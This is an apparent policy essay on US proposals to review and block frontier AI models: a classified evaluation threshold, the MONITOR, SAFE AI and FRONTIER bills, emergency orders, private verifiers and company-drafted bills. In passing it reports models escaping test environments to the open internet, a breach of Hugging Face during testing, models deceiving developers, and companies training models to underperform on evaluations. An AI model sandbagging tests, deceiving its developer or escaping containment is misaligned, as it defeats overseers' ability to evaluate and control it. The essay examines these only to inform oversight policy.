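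The classified threshold makes it difficult for an honest developer to know whether its model counts as a covered frontier model. The developer can ask, but the order does not explain when to ask again after changing the model.

Suppose the secret threshold is 60 points and a new model scores 52. Officials tell the developer only that the model is not covered. Over the next month, the developer gives the model better software tools, which would raise its score by 5 points, and then lets it reason for longer, which would add another 4. The model would now score 61, but nobody has repeated the test. The developer's own tests might show that the model has become better at hacking, but the developer can't know that it has passed the threshold.

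Asking for a full review of every update would slow the developer down. If it released a new version every six weeks and each review took 30 days, it would spend about 70% of its time waiting. Most developers would probably stop asking for reviews of updates that seemed small.

Officials could instead tell a few vetted employees how close the model came. In the example, the developer would learn that it had 8 points to spare and could return before using them up. This carries some risk, because a dishonest company might train its model to do badly on the test while keeping its real abilities. But the review is voluntary, so a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could much more easily stay out of it.

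A public list of changes that require a new test would help too, like the one California has for driverless cars. For AI models, the list might include further training above a certain amount, access to new kinds of tools, and a large increase in computation during use. None of this would reveal what the NSA tests or where it sets the threshold. Officials could also rerun the benchmark alone, which should take much less time than a full review.

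The threshold may change. Officials have to maintain the benchmark as well as create it, and they might lower the threshold if hackers found new ways to use existing models. A model that was not covered in June could then be covered in December, even if its developer had not changed it. The government would need to tell the developer, which might have millions of users by then.

Safeguards are harder still to review. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a test of that model without its safeguards would give both the same score. Fable 5 was suitable for the public because of its safeguards, and the June order apparently followed a report that someone could bypass part of them. Officials changed their minds about the model even though it had not been retrained. A useful review would therefore test safeguards separately, and developers would have to report serious safeguard failures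 after release. The unpublished framework may already provide for this, but only the government and the companies that have seen it would know.

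## Bills in Congress that would let the government block a model

Developers can decline the current federal review and release their models anyway. Three bills in Congress, none of which has passed, would remove that option for the most capable models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers wait for approval before each release. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on private verifiers and leave developers more freedom to set their own standards.

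By mid-September, lawmakers in both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

### How the three bills differ

The bills share a structure, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and states could keep or pass stricter laws. The main differences concern who does the testing and what a developer needs before it can release a model:

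| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Condition for release | Government approval | No binding federal safety standard | Testing, and compliance with government standards |
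| How officials stop a model | They withhold approval | They issue an order | The Commerce Secretary blocks the release |

These differences would matter most when officials fall behind. Suppose developers want to release 15 models in three months, but evaluators can examine only 10. Under the MONITOR Act, the other five would have to wait, even if they were harmless. The SAFE AI Act would probably have the same effect, because its evaluators must test a model before the company deploys it. If developers could instead release a model unless officials objected, five would reach the public unexamined, including any dangerous ones.

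The strength of a gate depends partly on staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) critiques an earlier federal blueprint and concludes that the blueprint's gate would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models.

### MONITOR: approval before release

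Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call the bill a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. OpenAI, for example, held back GPT-5.6 until officials agreed to its launch. A law would at least apply to every developer above the threshold, whereas the present system depends on which companies officials approach and which cooperate.

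An approval law has to settle what happens when an approved model changes. If only the first version needs approval, a developer could get a chatbot approved and later let it run programs and spend money. If every update needs approval, developers will put off useful fixes. The regulator could approve planned changes in advance, as the FDA does for some medical devices, but that would help only with predictable updates. The developer would still need to return to the regulator whenever its own tests revealed an unexpected ability.

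Developers would also need a firm deadline for decisions and a quick appeal. Without a deadline, a regulator could block a model by never answering the application, and would not have to give a reason or issue an order that a court can review, as it would for a formal denial.

### SAFE: evaluators inside the company

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test each model before the company released it or used it internally, and the model would have to meet government standards. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill would also require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and give companies due process, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

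Testing before internal use would close a gap in most release gates. It would not necessarily have prevented the breach of Hugging Face, which began during a test. But an evaluator based at OpenAI might have heard about the alert of 27 June and objected when staff let the test continue. Evaluators who spend years in one company may adopt its views, so CAISI should rotate them.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could have used such a rule to claim its costs from OpenAI. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful even where evaluators miss something, but it does less to prevent a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

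The draft's most unusual provision would let CAISI require a developer to set and keep to a maximum rate of growth in its models' capabilities or in what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

Limits on inputs are easier to enforce but less accurate. Suppose CAISI allowed each new model to use three times the training computation of the last. Officials could check the plan before training began. But a developer that also made its training twice as efficient would get the benefit of a sixfold increase while staying within the limit.

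A limit on capabilities addresses the actual concern, but developers already disagree about how to measure them. In late November, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan answered on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A developer may also learn that a model exceeds the limit only after training it, so the rule would have to say whether the developer may keep the model and who may use it. CAISI would do best to start with a limit on inputs, backed by tests during training, and tighten it if capabilities rose faster than expected.

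The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the bill's other measures would begin 18 months after it became law. If it became law in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. Some of the delay is hard to avoid, since CAISI must write standards and hire evaluators, but it could start testing models with its current staff while it writes the rest of the rules.

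### What the FRONTIER Act looked like in July

Trahan's bill began as a joint effort with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. They and four co-sponsors, two from each party, introduced the first version on 23 July as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that this version reused the sections on frontier models from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released seven weeks earlier.

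The July bill sorted developers into tiers, with more duties at each level. The figures come from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

| Tier | Who belongs | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, report incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year |
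| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire an independent verification organisation for continuing assessment |

The July bill improved on the state laws by counting spending as well as revenue. A start-up that had spent $2 billion and earned $60 million would count as large under the bill but not in California. A start-up with no revenue would still be exempt from the framework and the audit, however much it spent.

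The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed four kinds of reportable incident, similar to those in California's law. California requires a report of a stolen model or a loss of control only if someone is injured or killed, but the Act would have required one even if nobody was hurt. Developers would also have had to report a model deceiving them, if the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Only the fourth kind of incident required actual harm, resulting from a catastrophic risk. Developers would have had 72 hours to report, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

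The breach of Hugging Face would very likely have qualified as a loss of control. It is less certain that the events of May, when OpenAI's models reached the open internet during testing, would have qualified, because the bill's definitions do not specify when a developer has lost control. An agent that leaves its test environment for a minute and does nothing might or might not count. The regulator could settle this with a list of examples.

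### Emergency orders

The July bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defined catastrophic risk in almost the same way as the state laws, with thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage.

The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting 45 days on a preliminary finding. The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip the warning in an emergency. A final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days, so the two orders together could keep a model offline for about four and a half months before the Secretary had to justify a renewal.

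Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to the federal district court in Washington. Violations could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violations would be a crime.

This procedure was much fairer than the June order against Anthropic's models, which came without details of the security concern. The July bill might also have prevented that order, because it made its procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would have had to argue that a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards threatened a catastrophe, or find other grounds for acting. Officials might well have tried other grounds, since the bill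 did not abolish export controls.

The threshold for an order was probably too high. A model might help criminals shut down hospital computers, with each attack causing $20 million in losses and a few deaths. The Secretary could not use the emergency power even after ten such attacks, because no single attack would come near the threshold. A power to restrict one function of a model, such as its ability to run programs, could reasonably have a lower threshold than a power to take the whole model offline.

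### Changes to models and to the thresholds

The July bill defined a substantial modification as a significant change to a model's deployment that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples were a new feature, a new option for customers to fine-tune the model, and the release of the model's parameters. The regulator would have had 180 days to write more exact criteria. Having the regulator set them would have been better than letting each developer decide what counts, as the state laws do.

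But a developer that substantially modified a model only had to publish a new report. It did not need permission or a new outside test before releasing the modified version. Because the definition of a substantial modification concerned changes in deployment, it did not clearly cover a dangerous ability that users discovered in an unchanged model.

The regulator could also raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If it can raise a threshold to exempt harmless models, it should also be able to lower it to cover dangerous models that developers built with less computation.

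### State laws and the revised bill

The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers related to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. Trahan's office named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets. States could still have regulated how people use AI, protected children and set rules for their own purchases.

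In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Peters, a California Democrat, defended the bill as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but argued that it would do more harm than good because it would override state laws so broadly. In a September letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), at least 18 organisations, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked the Senate for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

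Trahan changed course in November with a revised bill. It sets a federal minimum and adds a category for catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, although Trahan says they are still talking.

A federal minimum is the better choice while the technology is changing this fast. Congress took until 2026 to produce serious bills on frontier models and might take years to correct a mistake in one. States can act sooner, as California did. Congress could limit the cost to companies by overriding only the state rules that directly conflict with federal ones.

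### Who should check the developers?

The MONITOR and FRONTIER acts would both rely on independent verification organisations licensed by the government. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which campaigns for this approach, argues that lawmakers cannot write perfect rules for a technology that changes so quickly. He wants a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes" (quoted in Capitol Releases).

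The July version of FRONTIER shows how such a market might work. An applicant for a verifier's licence would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff and how it would keep its methods up to date. The regulator would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. A licensed verifier could see a developer's unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could then issue an emergency order.

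The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. Suppose a verifier estimates that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 100,000 people, which is an expected 10 deaths a year. If the model also saves 50 lives a year through better diagnoses, it passes. But nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented disaster accurately. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the model causes an expected 100 deaths a year and should fail. A verifier that wanted to please its client could pass the model by choosing a lower estimate.

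A verifier would be strongly tempted to go easy on a developer because the developer chooses and hires it. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five leading developers. A verifier that served all five and lost one would lose about a fifth of its business, so it might hesitate to report problems. The July bill tried to correct for this by requiring the regulator to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had pointed out the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This is a good rule, but a nervous verifier might list every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

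Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, said that the audits and data sharing in the earlier draft could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Strict confidentiality rules could reduce that risk but not eliminate it, because any outsider who can check a safety claim properly will learn something valuable.

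The institute suggests that, because there are so few developers to check, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. The SAFE AI Act uses government testing, which looks like the better option for the few largest developers. Private verifiers would still be useful for smaller companies and for specialised tests. If Congress prefers private verifiers for everyone, the regulator should assign them to developers and collect the fees itself, so that no verifier depends on pleasing the company it examines.

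### What the companies want

Anthropic wrote its own draft bill and showed it to lawmakers in private, Politico reported in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Registered evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The draft would also override some state laws.

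Anthropic's draft bill set thresholds for harm close to those in the July FRONTIER Act, but the two differed more in who could act first. FRONTIER would let the Commerce Secretary stop a model and defend the decision afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would have the department ask a judge to block it (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*). Going through a judge offers more protection against an arbitrary order, but a dangerous model could stay in use while lawyers argued about whether the risk was imminent.

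Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill put business interests ahead of safety and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Other critics accused the company of deciding how many deaths were acceptable, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). That charge is unfair, since a threshold for emergency action does not make smaller harms legal. Hashim's criticism is stronger. After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

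The government had taken two of Anthropic's models offline in June, and within weeks of the leak the company sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Its shareholders stood to gain a great deal from a law that made sudden suspensions rarer. Anthropic said the draft reflected proposals it had promoted openly since June.

OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory national safety rules. It had supported licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS, so the request was not a complete reversal. But OpenAI was also under pressure over the Hugging Face breach, and national rules might be easier for it to follow than several states' rules. Large companies can also afford compliance staff that a new competitor cannot. None of this makes the request wrong. Because OpenAI would have to obey the rules, its proposal is useful evidence that they are workable but poor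 evidence that they are strict enough.

### Other bills, and the question of which agency decides

Other proposals would give the power to different officials. The American AI Security Act would assign the review to the NSA, which already selects the models for the voluntary review. The NSA understands hacking better than almost any other agency, but it has no similar reputation in biology, and it keeps most of its work secret. A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

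In September, Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarising a Reuters report). A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. It adapts to new dangers more easily than a list of required tests, but companies may not learn what counts as reasonable until somebody sues.

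Congress should choose one agency to make the final decision and require the others to advise it. If Commerce, Homeland Security and the NSA could each stop a model under a different law, a developer might satisfy one and still face an order from another. Each agency might also assume that another was monitoring the model.

### The original argument for licensing

The detailed case for licensing frontier models dates from July 2023, when Markus Anderljung and co-authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper argued that these models pose three problems for ordinary regulation: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release; developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use; and the abilities can spread quickly, because others copy, steal or reproduce the model.

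The paper concluded that industry promises would not be enough. Governments would need safety standards, as well as registration and reporting so that officials could see what developers were building. They would also need a way to enforce these rules, and one option was to require a licence to develop or deploy frontier models. The paper noted that a licensing system could slow innovation or fall under the influence of the companies it regulated.

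Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed something similar that September. Their framework would have required companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent oversight body. To qualify, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. Another bipartisan group of senators, including Mitt Romney and Jack Reed, later proposed federal oversight of frontier models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, according to the Office of Sen. Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

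Blumenthal and Hawley tied the licence to how a company works, whereas the MONITOR Act requires approval for each model. Licensing the company makes updates much simpler, because the licence stays valid when the model changes, but a careful company can still build a dangerous model. A sensible law could license the developer and require separate approval only for models that reach a new level of danger.

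The breach of Hugging Face strengthened the 2023 argument by showing how an unreleased model can surprise the people testing it. The argument is strongest for sudden, permanent harm, which incident reports come too late to prevent.

### Can a test justify approval?

Critics of licensing are right, statistically, that no test can certify a model as safe. Suppose evaluators try 3,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. If the requests are a fair sample, they can be 95% confident that the model would comply with fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such requests. If people make a million of these requests a year, up to about 1,000 could still succeed. The real number might be higher, since attackers look for the requests most likely to work.

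The usual reply is that a gate only has to keep out some dangerous models, not prove that the others are safe. A model that helps with 1 in 10 dangerous requests would almost certainly fail this test, and stopping it would be worthwhile. But this argument doesn't hold for the worst harms, where a single success may be enough. It also depends on the public understanding how little approval means. Approval should therefore expire or reopen when new evidence appears, and the regulator should publish what it did not test.

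### Small companies and open models

Licensing can also protect large companies from competition. *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, warned that the bureaucracy in California's SB 1047 would make new models hard to sell and seriously hinder development in the state.

High thresholds address much of this concern. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer needed an independent verifier only after it had spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. A verifier that cost $50 million over the same period would add at most 0.5% to that spending. The thresholds do less to protect a company that has just crossed them. A two-month delay that would inconvenience a company with five successful products could ruin a challenger with only one. The regulator could help by reviewing applications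 in order of arrival and publishing how long each one took.

Open-weight models are a harder problem because nobody can recall the copies. Supporters of licensing can fairly argue that this makes a check before release more important, since it is the last chance to act. The July FRONTIER Act partly reflected this reasoning by treating the release of a model's parameters as a substantial modification. But an American law cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing its model abroad, and Americans could download it within hours. If the rules kept American open models off the market, some users would switch to foreign ones that no American official had tested.

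A gate on American models can still give defenders time to prepare. If a foreign open model with the same hacking capabilities appears six months later, hospitals and banks will have had that time to repair their software. This benefit depends on the government and the developer warning them during the delay, and it disappears if foreign developers catch up.

### Expertise and delay

Officials may not know enough to judge the models, and this is a bigger obstacle than the number of people needed. If five developers each submitted a new version every six weeks, the regulator would receive about 45 a year. A team of ten could examine one in six weeks, so six teams could handle them all. Those 60 or so people would be far fewer than the federal government employs to inspect meat.

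Finding the right 60 people is harder, because AI companies also want to hire them and can pay much more. Private verifiers face the same shortage. Congress could allow higher salaries and bring in specialists for a year or two at a time, though people who expect to return to the industry may be reluctant to offend it. Nobody can yet answer some questions, such as how to prove that a model isn't hiding its abilities, and higher salaries won't solve those quickly.

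Even an expert regulator would cause delays, which also harm people. A model that finds flaws in software can help defenders repair them, and a month's wait gives attackers another month to find the same flaws. The best remedy is to give trusted users early access, as the voluntary federal system does. This works well for hospitals and banks that already have a relationship with the developer, but it does little for a small town's water company, which may be overlooked.

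A legal deadline for the regulator's review would limit delays, but Congress would have to decide what happens when the regulator misses it. Automatic approval would suit models with modest abilities. If a model has already shown dangerous abilities, its release should wait until officials finish the review, and they should have to explain the delay to a court.

### Prospects in the next Congress

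The bills are unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends in early January. Any that don't pass will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The Democrats who wrote most of these proposals will then be in a stronger position. They won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act, which Maloy supports, has a Republican sponsor so far.
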